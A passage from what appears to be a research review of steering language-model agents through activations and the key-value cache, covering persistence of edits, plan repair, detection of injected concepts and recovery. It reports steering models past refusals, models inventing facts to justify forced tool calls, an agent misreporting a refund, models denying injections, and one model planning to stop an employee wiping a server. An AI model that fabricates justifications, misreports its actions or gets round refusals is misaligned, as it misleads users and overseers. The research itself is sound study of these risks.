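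Zhu and Zhu do not determine whether a lasting internal state or the generated tokens carry the effect. They prove that, for one attention head with everything else held fixed, the right change to an existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a word to the prompt. An edit left in the cache could therefore work like an instruction that doesn't appear in the log. Alternatively, the model might write early in its reasoning that it will answer in plain text, and then follow what it wrote. Running token-only and state-only versions of their experiment would show which explanation is right.

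In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), Yang, Meier and colleagues steered reasoning models toward complying with 100 harmful requests that the models had refused. Steering worked less well when the researchers kept the original chain of thought than when the model wrote a new one under steering. Giving the model a chain of thought written under steering also influenced it when steering was switched off. So with continuous steering, part of the effect came from the text and part from the activations.

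When an edit carries forward through the cache, the values seem to matter more than the keys, which set where the model attends. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering refusal, found that freezing the attention pattern made little difference, while removing the steering vector's effect on the values greatly weakened the steering. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steered by changing only the cached values, and doing so in the middle third of the layers worked as well as in every layer. An operator might therefore influence what the agent takes from an earlier message without changing how much it attends to that message. A check of attention patterns alone could miss this.

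### Repeating the edit at every token

When a method steers at every generated token, each edit lands on text and cache entries that earlier edits have already changed. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use a simple model of this, which, leaving out random noise, is:

sₜ₊₁ = φsₜ + gmₜ + c

Here s measures how closely the hidden state matches the target behavior, mₜ is 1 if the researcher steers token t and 0 otherwise, g is the size of the push, and c is a constant. The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of s that carries over to the next token.

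After a single edit, the extra push is g at the next token, then gφ, then gφ², shrinking each time. If the researcher edits every token, the remaining effects add up, and the total approaches g/(1 − φ), which is twice the size of one push when φ = 0.5 and ten times when φ = 0.9. So a strength that looks safe when tested on one token could be far too high over a long response. Real models don't follow such a simple rule, and Eshraghi and colleagues use it only to work out when their own method should remain stable. But they did find that steering every token makes the text less fluent as the strength increases.

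One method steers only a limited share of the tokens, choosing those where the model has recently fallen behind the target. With the same number of edits, it shifted traits such as toxicity more than older ways of choosing tokens did, and it harmed fluency less. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) uses a simpler method that starts with strong steering and weakens it as the response goes on, which makes the text less repetitive.

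Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, avoid the problem by editing the cache once. They let the model process the prompt normally, then change the stored key K and value V of one token at every layer:

K′ = K + cₖSₖ and V′ = V + cᵥSᵥ

Sₖ and Sᵥ are differences of means, computed from stored keys and values instead of hidden states, and cₖ and cᵥ are the strengths. With ordinary steering, a change at layer 10 passes into layer 11, and a second edit at layer 11 adds to it. Belitsky and colleagues change a token's stored keys and values after the model has finished processing that token, so changing its layer-10 entry can't alter its layer-11 entry. Later tokens read the changed entries, but the researchers add nothing to those tokens directly.

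They used the method to make six small models reason step by step on four sets of questions. In their results, it beat the unedited model in 20 of 24 combinations of model and question set, and beat ordinary activation steering in 19. Most of the gains over the unedited model were under three points. The method targeted a style of reasoning, and each test ended with a single answer.

Using cache steering to override one decision may also affect later steps, a drawback these tests couldn't show. The changed entries stay in the cache, where every later token can attend to them. This is useful if an operator wants the shop's agent to be more careful throughout a conversation. But if the operator only wants it to search once, the entries may still push it to search ten steps later, when it should be writing the reply.

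### Changing the reasoning or changing the hidden state

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared edits to text with edits to activations in the same agent. The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, the model on which Arghal and colleagues' single-layer edits had no effect. It had to cross a small grid, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Its input at each step included the whole grid and whether it held the key, but none of its earlier moves or reasoning.

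The researchers wanted to know whether the agent made bad moves because it lacked information or because it failed to act on it. They used probes to estimate the agent's belief about where it was and whether it had the key. From its past choices, they estimated how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is then the value lost by the move it made:

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move taken

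Both expected values are averages over the positions where the agent might be, weighted by its estimated belief in each. In a made-up example, moving up is worth 3.95 and moving right is worth 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48. Over 3,194 real decisions, the average gap fell from 0.47 before the agent reasoned to 0.27 afterwards. But the probes located the agent less accurately after reasoning than before, so the reasoning apparently helped the agent act on its information without improving its knowledge of the grid.

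Okcu and colleagues studied how a choice forms by interrupting the agent's reasoning at many points and making it pick a move immediately. Its pick changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. The agent then wrote roughly another 500 tokens of reasoning without changing its pick.

In one test of text edits, the agent received the grid from one decision and part of its reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The agent put a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 on the move that matched the reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 on the move it had originally chosen for that grid. Another test added a sentence in which the agent says it should double-check and then names its second-choice move as correct. This sentence switched the agent's choice every time when it was less than 70% sure of its eventual move, and in 62.5% of cases when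 it was at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

The activation edits targeted the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where the researchers could predict fairly well how decided the agent was. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of the same length. Replacing a few dimensions of the hidden states with those from a run that preferred another move never produced the intended move, while replacing the full hidden states of all 12 tokens produced it in 20.8% of cases at the most effective layer.

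The comparison is somewhat unfair to the activation edits. The added sentence names the move outright, while nobody knows of a vector that reliably steers this model's moves, so the vectors tested may have been poor. The edits may also have failed for a more general reason, which is that they covered at most the last 12 tokens of the agent's reasoning, whose median length was 1,480 tokens. When the agent picked its move, it could still attend to everything before those 12 tokens, including the arguments for its original choice.

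In a longer task, an override would also compete with the agent's earlier reasoning. If the shop's agent has written three paragraphs about why it can answer from memory, one edited hidden state has to outweigh the cache entries for all of them. Adding an instruction may not be enough either. When Okcu and colleagues told their agent to ignore the mismatched reasoning, its move changed in only 5.8% of cases.

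### What the action leaves behind

Okcu and colleagues measured only the next move. Their agent starts each step without any memory, so an edit at one step could affect the next only by putting the agent in a different square. Most agents also keep a transcript, and the result of each action is added to it as new text. Once the shop's agent has searched, its transcript contains a policy page, whether or not it would have searched without the edit.

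This may be the strongest of the three routes, although the evidence is indirect. In Mehta and Datta's experiment, the retrieved documents predicted variation in run length better than the hidden states did. Results can also be irreversible, as when an edit makes the agent send a refund and removing the vector afterwards doesn't return the money.

### When the software clears the cache

Some agent frameworks keep the cache between steps, so the model processes only the new result. Others clear it and make the model reread the whole transcript. None of these studies tested how this difference affects an edit in an agent, so what follows is reasoning from how the cache works.

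Suppose the operator's edit makes the shop's agent search, and the framework clears the cache while the search runs. When the policy page arrives, the model recomputes every key and value from the full transcript. This replaces the altered entries with the ones the model would have computed without an edit. The only remaining effect of the edit is that the search took place.

The token-only version in *REACT* is close to a test of whether an edit still has an effect after the software clears the cache. It leaves the model with the changed token in its text and an unedited hidden state, as would happen if the software cleared the cache one token after the edit. This version kept about 98% of the gain. In Shih and colleagues' task, the edit should be lost if the software cleared the cache before the model wrote its next state, because the text would still show the original state.

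In long tasks, many frameworks also have the model summarize the transcript and continue from the summary. The agent then loses whatever the summary omits. If the summary records what the policy page says but omits the agent's earlier argument for answering from memory, the agent will keep the result of the override but lose the reasoning against it. If the summary omits the search, the agent may face the same decision again. The edit could also influence the summary itself, because the model may write it while the altered entries are still in the cache. The effect of a temporary change to the activations would then persist in the summary's text.

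Notes can last even longer, because an agent that saves what it has learned to a file may read that file in another conversation weeks later. If the agent has made up a reason for the search, it could save that reason in the notes too.

An operator who wants an edit to last would have to reapply it each time the model rebuilds the cache. The same is true of methods such as *Memory Inception* (2026), which stores a written reminder in extra cache slots at a few selected layers. Adding the reminder to the prompt as ordinary text avoids this problem, but then the agent can read it.

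Keeping the cache also has risks. To save computing time, software often reuses the stored entries for a passage that many conversations share, such as the shop's standing instructions. If an operator edits those entries and the software looks them up by the passage's text, it could load the edited version into another customer's conversation. Servers also clear old entries when they run short of memory, so the same override could last for ten steps in a quiet test and disappear after one when the server is busy.

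## Does the agent's plan still make sense after the edit?

After an override, the agent may rebuild its plan around the new action, or it may take the new action but keep the beliefs, promises and subgoals it formed for the old one. Keeping them hardly matters if an operator makes the shop's agent search the returns policy, since the agent only reads a page it thought it didn't need. It matters much more if the agent has already told a customer what it is about to do.

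The best evidence that an agent can rebuild its plan after an edit comes from a small neural network that plays a puzzle game. Contradictions have been found in tests of language models, but most of those tests stop after one decision.

### Rerouting a puzzle-solving agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They edited the activations of this network, which isn't a language model, and let it play each level to the end.

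The researchers first trained probes to read the agent's plan. The agent's network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board at each of its three layers. One probe uses these numbers to predict whether the agent will later step onto the square, and from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe chooses between up, down, left, right and never. Together, the predictions for all the squares form a route.

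The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. The unedited agent takes the short route. To send it the long way, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that first move. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in another 200 they were for a box. The researchers counted an edit as successful only if the agent took the long route and also solved the level, so the rest of its plan had to keep working. These are the success rates:

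| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. Each figure is an average over five sets, and for the agent's route the standard deviation was 33 to 38 points, so some sets worked often and others hardly at all. One possible reason they worked is that any large change to the squares of the short route disrupts the plan to use it, leaving only the long route.

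The table shows results for vectors at their original length. Edits with much shorter or much longer vectors succeeded less often. Adding direction vectors to more squares of the long route helped at low strengths but did harm at high ones.

Success also fell without the "never" vectors, especially for the agent's own route. The edit often had to remove the old route as well as encode the new one. This is a bad sign for overrides of language agents, which usually push toward a new action but leave the argument for the old one in the transcript.

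In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded by the probes after four steps followed the long route, so the agent had apparently formed a new plan rather than just being pushed off course one move at a time. Another experiment suggests that the network can also adjust parts of its plan that nobody edited. In these levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto that target straight away blocks the corridor for good. The unedited agent failed all 200 levels. The researchers then edited the second layer to encode only that the agent would later step into the entrance. With this edit, the agent first pushed the box out of the way in many levels.

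### How the network finds another route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network builds paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Where a path meets an obstacle, the network stores a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases its last few steps. Stronger paths also suppress weaker ones that conflict with them. Adding "never" to a square may therefore work much like putting a wall there, and the network can already plan around walls.

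The researchers also found separate parts of the network that hold only the next move. Editing these changed the move in about 99% of cases, compared with 86% for the parts that hold the boxes' planned paths. As with last-layer edits in language models, changing the next action was easier than changing the plan behind it.

Harder levels gave weaker results. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used much the same edit as the ask-or-act study. They raised a probe's score for the chosen direction to a fixed value, unless it was already higher, and set the scores of the other directions to zero.

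With the fixed value at 30, editing a box's planned direction changed its movement as intended in 49% of cases. In many of the failures, the intended push would have left the box stuck against a wall. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, the rate rose to 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own planned direction worked in 7% of cases, or 21% by the more generous count. These rates measure the response to an edit at a given step, not whether the agent went on to solve the level.

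When the researchers stopped pushing the network toward a worse plan, it usually found a better one and followed it, though they don't say how often. They suspect that their edits left contradictory information in the network, because the edits changed only the activations for the square where the box or agent currently was. The activations for the other squares could still encode the old route.

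### Why a game board makes this easier

Sokoban makes it unusually easy for an agent to rebuild its plan. The network sees the whole board at every step and each move has a predictable result, so it can work out a new route from wherever the edit leaves it. Both routes also lead to the same goal. The network has not produced any messages announcing its route or any written reasoning for the short one.

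The shop's agent lacks relevant information, including what a customer has done since reading the agent's last email and why the operator wanted a different action. Its transcript also contains conclusions that were true only under the old plan.

Bush and colleagues also repeated the "never" edit at every step, so their results show that the network can carry out a different plan while the edit continues, but not that a single edit is enough.

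### Justifying a choice the model didn't make

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model that writes out its reasoning can give reasons for the action an edit has pushed it toward. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied this in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each model received a request and a list of tools, and had to decide whether to call one. The requests came from the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks, which include requests that none of the available tools can handle.

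The steering vector was a difference of means between tool calls and other responses, measured just before the reasoning began. The researchers added or subtracted it throughout prefill and decoding. For each combination of model, benchmark and direction, they used 100 requests that had played no part in building the vector. The table gives the percentage of choices that flipped at each of three strengths, with reasoning switched on:

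| Model and benchmark | Strengths | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed toward a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 26, 49 | 16, 38, 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6, 12, 26 | 11, 32, 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10, 9, 11 | 3, 13, 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9, 27, 58 | 29, 52, 79 |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and no choices flipped. This is good evidence that the direction mattered, although they tested only one control direction.

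The edits flipped fewer of Qwen's choices when reasoning was switched off. Even the strongest edits then flipped only 18 to 29% of them. One possible explanation is that the researchers steered every token, so a model that writes more receives more edits. Another is that, when reasoning, the model writes a few sentences in favor of the new choice and then follows them.

The edits often made the reasoning longer, even when the model's choice didn't change. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from tool calls on When2Call, its average reasoning grew from 537 to 741 tokens in cases where the choice flipped, and from 208 to 477 in cases where it didn't. Unusually long reasoning is therefore a poor indicator of whether an override worked.

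In the same figures, the choices that flipped were ones the model had reasoned about for longer without the edit. This held in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, though in one case the difference was tiny. The model may have been less settled on those choices to begin with, which might have made them easier to override.

### "Baby Shark" and the volume control

In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was a volume control. Without the edit, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With the edit, it first wrote that the tool only adjusts the volume, then that the user might want to play the song with that tool. It concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and called the tool with that value.

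Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare each edited response with the unedited one and place it in one of six categories. The counts below are totals over both models and both benchmarks, for choices that flipped and on which the two judges agreed:

| How the edited response differed | Pushed toward a tool call | Pushed away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| It invented facts, default values or user intentions | 108 | 4 |
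| It acknowledged an obstacle, then dismissed it on weak grounds | 48 | 0 |
| It argued fluently for the new action, with no visible conflict | 1 | 23 |
| It hedged or re-examined the question much more | 0 | 29 |
| It argued for one action, then changed direction | 4 | 32 |
| It showed no meaningful difference | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 161 | 88 |

When the edit produced a tool call, the model nearly always invented support for it or, as in the "Baby Shark" example, dismissed an obstacle. When the edit prevented a call, the model usually hesitated instead of making it. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unedited model searched for one immediately. The edited model questioned whether the tool also needed the state, wrote nearly three times as much reasoning, and then asked the user for more details.

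The difference may come from the test cases more than from the models. The researchers pushed toward a tool call only where the unedited model had made none, often because no tool fitted or some detail was missing. In such cases, a model can hardly justify a call without making something up, but it can find a reason to hesitate over almost any request. If the override pushed it toward a sensible action, such as searching the returns policy, the model might not need to invent anything.

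The judges also knew which response came from the edited model and the direction of the edit, which could have influenced their labels. They disagreed on 7 to 38% of the pairs, depending on the setting. On the BFCL requests where the edit pushed toward a call, they most often disagreed about whether the model had invented support or dismissed an obstacle. This disagreement matters little here because both are ways of rationalizing the call.

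Esakkiraja and colleagues tested single decisions and ran no later steps, so we don't know what Qwen would have done once the volume was at 100 and no music was playing. It might have apologized or told the user that the song was on.

When Cox and colleagues steered models into giving wrong answers, the models sometimes stated a false premise that supported the answer. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then accepted a sentence about a basketball shot as plausible. In other cases, every premise was true but the answer didn't follow from them. A careful reader can catch this second error from an agent's log alone, but needs outside knowledge to catch an invented premise. At higher steering strengths, the models increasingly made both errors at once. These tests, too, ended with a single answer.

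### A changed fact beside an old conclusion

An agent can also accept a new fact and still act on a conclusion that depended on the old one. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) showed this by editing an agent's written reasoning rather than its activations. Their agents, which ran on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. The researchers selected decisions made while a particular file was locked and, for each one, created a second version of the history in which that file was unlocked.

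With its own reasoning, the agent never moved the locked file. When the researchers replaced all of that reasoning with what the agent had written for a version of the task where the file was unlocked, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases on the first model and 41 of 104 on the second. In those cases, it followed the replacement reasoning even though the earlier history still showed that the file was locked.

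Then they changed "locked" to "unlocked" in the explicit statements about the lock and left the rest of the reasoning as it was. They could do this in 185 of those cases across the two models, and the agent didn't move the file in any of them. One edited passage read "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)" but later included the conclusion that a different file was the only unlocked one, and the agent acted on that conclusion.

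The small edit did make the command to move the file more probable, by about a quarter as much as replacing all the reasoning did. It also missed some statements, such as those that called the file "it", so some of the old evidence remained. Even so, the agent seems to have relied more on its stated conclusion than on the fact beside it.

*Thought Branches* (2025) found a similar range of responses when researchers inserted sentences into a model's reasoning about how to stop an employee from wiping a server. It sorts the results into no effect, acknowledgement and a change of plan. In one case of acknowledgement, the model considered the new point but kept much the same plan. In another case, the inserted sentence cast doubt on the plan, and the model switched to emailing the company's leadership.

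New reasoning can help an agent drop an outdated conclusion, but it often fails to. In another of Mouseli and Moayedi's tests, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then a new event locked it. Without reasoning again, the agent running on Qwen3-8B still tried to move the file in 31 of 75 cases. When it kept its old notes but reasoned again before acting, it tried in 21. When the researchers removed the notes, it tried in only 10.

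The software also affects what the agent can reread. The standard chat format for these Qwen models deletes the reasoning from earlier turns but keeps the replies. An agent using this format would lose its private reasoning for an overridden choice at the next turn, but could still reread anything it had told a customer.

All of these are edits to text, and each test ended with one decision. Nobody has compared them with activation edits, which might change a conclusion along with the fact, or might leave both in place and change only the next action.

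### A constructed example: the refund

Suppose a customer has returned a $120 coat and the shop's agent is handling the case. The policy page promises a refund to the customer's card, but that morning the shop decided to give store credit for coats bought in a sale, and nobody has updated the page. The operator sees that the agent is about to refund the card and edits its activations so that it issues store credit instead.

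| Step | What the agent does | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It looks up the order and reads the policy page | There is nothing to undo |
| 2 | It emails the customer that $120 will reach her card within five days | No, although a second email could correct the first |
| 3 | It is about to refund the card, but the edit makes it issue $120 in store credit | Only until she spends the credit |
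| 4 | It emails her that her refund has gone through, and marks the order as refunded | The shop can correct the order, but it can't unsend the email |
| 5 | She writes that no money has arrived. The agent sees that the order is marked as refunded and tells her to contact her bank | No, she may already have called the bank |

The override worked, since the agent issued the credit, but the credit conflicts with what the agent read at step 1 and promised at step 2. At step 4, the agent continues with its old plan and confirms a refund that never took place. By step 5, it relies on the false entry in the order as evidence. It could also have made the opposite mistake at that point by noticing that it never refunded the card and paying the customer a second time.

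At step 3, the agent might write that store credit is better for the customer because it arrives at once, while a card refund takes five days. Both facts are true and the argument sounds considerate, so someone who read only that step would find nothing wrong with it. But the agent already promised something else in the email at step 2, and a reader will notice the conflict only by comparing the two steps. The judges in Esakkiraja and colleagues' study saw the unedited response beside the edited one, but someone reading the shop's log has no unedited response to compare.

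The edit also gave the agent no reason for the change. With a written instruction explaining the new rule, the agent could have apologized and corrected its email. It might have ignored the instruction, but it would have had the information it needed to repair its plan.

*Plover* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate computer interfaces, which shows the agent's plan as a list of completed and pending steps. Completed steps are fixed, and the user can have the agent revise only the pending ones. In the refund case, the promise would stay on the list as a completed step, and the pending step "confirm the refund" would be open to revision. The system works with text and doesn't edit activations, but an operator could pair an override with the same kind of list.

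The timing of the override also matters. If the operator had stepped in before the email at step 2, the agent would have had no promise to break. But it would still have believed the old policy, so its email might have promised a card refund anyway. The operator would have had to change both what the agent told the customer and what it did.

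## Does the agent notice the edit, and does it return to its first choice?

Suppose an operator's edit makes the shop's agent start a policy search, and one step later the agent abandons the search and answers from memory after all. This is recovery, which means that the agent gets back to its original course, for whatever reason. Recovery doesn't by itself show detection, which means that the agent can report that someone changed its activations. It also doesn't show deliberate opposition, which would mean that the agent goes back because it has detected the edit and wants to undo it.

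A model can detect an edit and still follow it, or recover from an edit without detecting it. Researchers have found both in ordinary models, mostly at low rates. None of the experiments described here shows a model deliberately opposing an edit.

### Detecting an injected concept

The best-known test of detection is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first published in October 2025. Lindsey tested nine of Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey told each model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" into its activations on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

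To inject the concept of bread, for example, Lindsey took the model's hidden state after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the result at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing through the answer. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before writing the concept's name, and it had to name the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already started writing about bread could infer the injection from its own text.

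Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The same vectors didn't make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" doesn't explain the result. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models tested, did best, but among the other models, the more capable ones didn't reliably perform better.

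Nobody warns an agent in the middle of a task about injections or asks whether it notices one. Lindsey came closer to this by asking only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of 50 trials with an injection, compared with 20% without one, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had detected anything. In some trials of the main experiment, the model denied the injection even though it visibly affected the answer. With the vector for "ocean", it wrote that it detected nothing and then added that the ocean remained calm.

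The injected concepts were also unrelated to the conversation. An edit that pushes the agent toward searching the returns policy fits a conversation about returns, so it might be harder to detect, though no experiment here tested that.

### Words put in the model's mouth

Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell its own output from inserted text. The prompt showed a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. Lindsey filled in the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident.

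Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added the vector for bread while the model read the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. The model now disowned the word less often, and in the published examples it made up a reason for having thought of it. Adding the vector after the inserted word didn't have this effect. The model therefore seems to check the word at least partly against its earlier activations, and editing those activations can mislead it.

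This suggests that an agent might respond differently to a forced action depending on how the operator forces it. If the operator types a search call into the transcript, the agent's earlier activations still favor answering from memory, so it may later call the search a mistake. The agent may instead accept the search as its own if the operator edits the hidden states that lead up to the call, because those states then match the action.

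The second effect may not last if the framework clears the cache between steps, because the edited states would be lost. Lindsey tested only single words in short conversations, so this is an inference about agents.

### How a model comes to report an edit

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, detects vectors injected into its activity. When the researchers injected vectors at layer 37, the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials and gave no false alarms. They broke the model's activity down into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and found two kinds that mattered for detection.

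The first kind of feature, called evidence carriers, sits just above the injected layer and numbers in the hundreds of thousands. Each becomes more active as the injection pushes the hidden state further in a particular direction. Together they suppress the second kind, called gates, which sit higher up and make the model answer "No" by default. If the evidence carriers suppress the gates enough, the model answers "Yes".

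When the researchers removed the most important gates' response to the injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Ablating the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity, as expected if the carriers normally suppress it.

The ability to detect injections seems to come from training on pairs of responses, in which the model learns to prefer the better one. Before any chat training, Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The researchers also tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. OLMo began to distinguish the two cases only after training on pairs. Further training on the preferred responses alone didn't have this effect.

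Models also don't show all of their ability to detect edits by default. In Gemma, ablating a direction linked to refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower strength, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's failure to report an edit is therefore weak evidence that it didn't detect the edit internally.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarizes the experiment most relevant to agents, by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They steered a Qwen model only during the first turn of a conversation and asked it about the steering in the second, so any sign of the edit had to come from the key-value cache. The model detected the edit in 0.3% of cases, but in 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection works. A model can therefore sometimes report an edit after it has ended, if the cache is kept and the prompt includes this kind of information.

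### What the reports respond to

A model may say "yes" because it has detected a change to its activations or because something merely seems unusual. Lindsey's trials can't distinguish these explanations, because the model's state was unusual exactly when there was an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two explanations in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic.

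Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often labeled these new trials as injections too. When the researchers added manipulation through text as an answer option, Llama's accuracy was close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test doesn't establish that a model monitors its own activations, though they leave open the possibility that models can.

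A vague sense that something is wrong could matter as much to the shop's operator as real introspection, since either could make the agent hesitate. But a strange email from a customer would also trigger that vague sense, and an edit that leads to an ordinary search might not.

The reports can also be wrong about what changed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can detect that something happened but can't reliably identify the concept involved, often naming a common, concrete one instead. An agent with this limitation might report an edit but be unable to identify which of its choices had changed.

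In small models, the reports may not reflect detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared a question about injected thoughts with a factual question whose correct answer was "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, steering raised the model's preference for "Yes" by about the same amount on both questions. This model had a general bias toward "yes", which Lindsey's control had ruled out as an explanation for Opus 4.1's reports.

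### Models trained to detect steering

Training can make detection far more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. The researchers added each vector once, at the last prompt token, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Someone could override an agent's decision in the same way.

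After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of edits on 121 concepts that were not in the training, up from 7.9% before. It named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the seven models gave a false alarm on trials without an edit. Gemma 2 9B detected almost none of the edits at strengths below 1, but over 90% at strength 2.

The models learned to recognize particular directions. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of vectors that closely resembled those in its training, even when the researchers had built them by another method. It detected almost none of the vectors that pointed elsewhere, and no random ones. The training partly explains the result for random vectors, because it included them as cases where the right answer was "no". A model with this training could miss an override whose vector came from an unfamiliar method.

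Fonseca Rivera and Africa then tested whether better detection helped the models resist. They steered five of them toward a plausible wrong answer on 150 factual questions, at six strengths. The last two columns show how often the model gave that wrong answer, averaged over the strengths:

| Model | Edits detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer before training | Steered to the wrong answer after training |
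|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer after training, but detection itself may not have made them more vulnerable. At high strengths, the original models often wrote nonsense, which didn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent.

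The fine-tuning also did general damage. Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, compared with 1% before. We can't separate the effect of learning to detect edits from that of fine-tuning in general, because the trained models were compared with the originals and not with models fine-tuned on another task. But the results show that a model can report an edit very reliably without being any better at withstanding it.

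### Restarting an answer under steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence on recovery in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five models for 38 ordinary explanations, such as how to calculate probability or fold a fitted sheet. As the models answered, they used the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature to steer every generated token toward an unrelated topic. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

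A separate model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, looked for places where the steered model openly started again, with words such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a proper explanation. The first attempt scored 0. The second scored 75, losing points for a stray reference to a law of optics.

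Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. In 3.8% of all responses, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. The rate was below 1% in the other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters. The models also differed in architecture and training, so size may not be the reason. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering.

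Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated one. At lower strengths the model hardly went off topic, and at higher strengths its text became repetitive and incoherent. Vectors built from random Wikipedia articles produced restarts with improvement at a similar rate (3.6% of 278 responses), so the effect doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders.

The true rate of recovery could be higher, because the judge counted only explicit restarts. The researchers also tried a judge designed to detect gradual recovery, but they didn't rely on it because it gave high scores to many responses in which a human rater saw little or no recovery.

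The more serious limitation for operator overrides is that the researchers steered only toward irrelevant topics. They excluded features that were active in a normal answer to the prompt. Where they had labels for the features, they also excluded the more abstract half, because models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal. The remaining steering produced obvious mistakes, such as mentioning body positions in an explanation of probability. If an override made an agent run a policy search in reply to a question about returns, the action would be sensible, and nothing in the transcript would make it look like a mistake. The 3.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent would reverse an override.

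### Reading the text or resisting the steering

A model could restart its answer because it detects the steering itself or because it detects that the text it has already written is off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues ran a prefilling control, in which they gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses as the start of its own answer.

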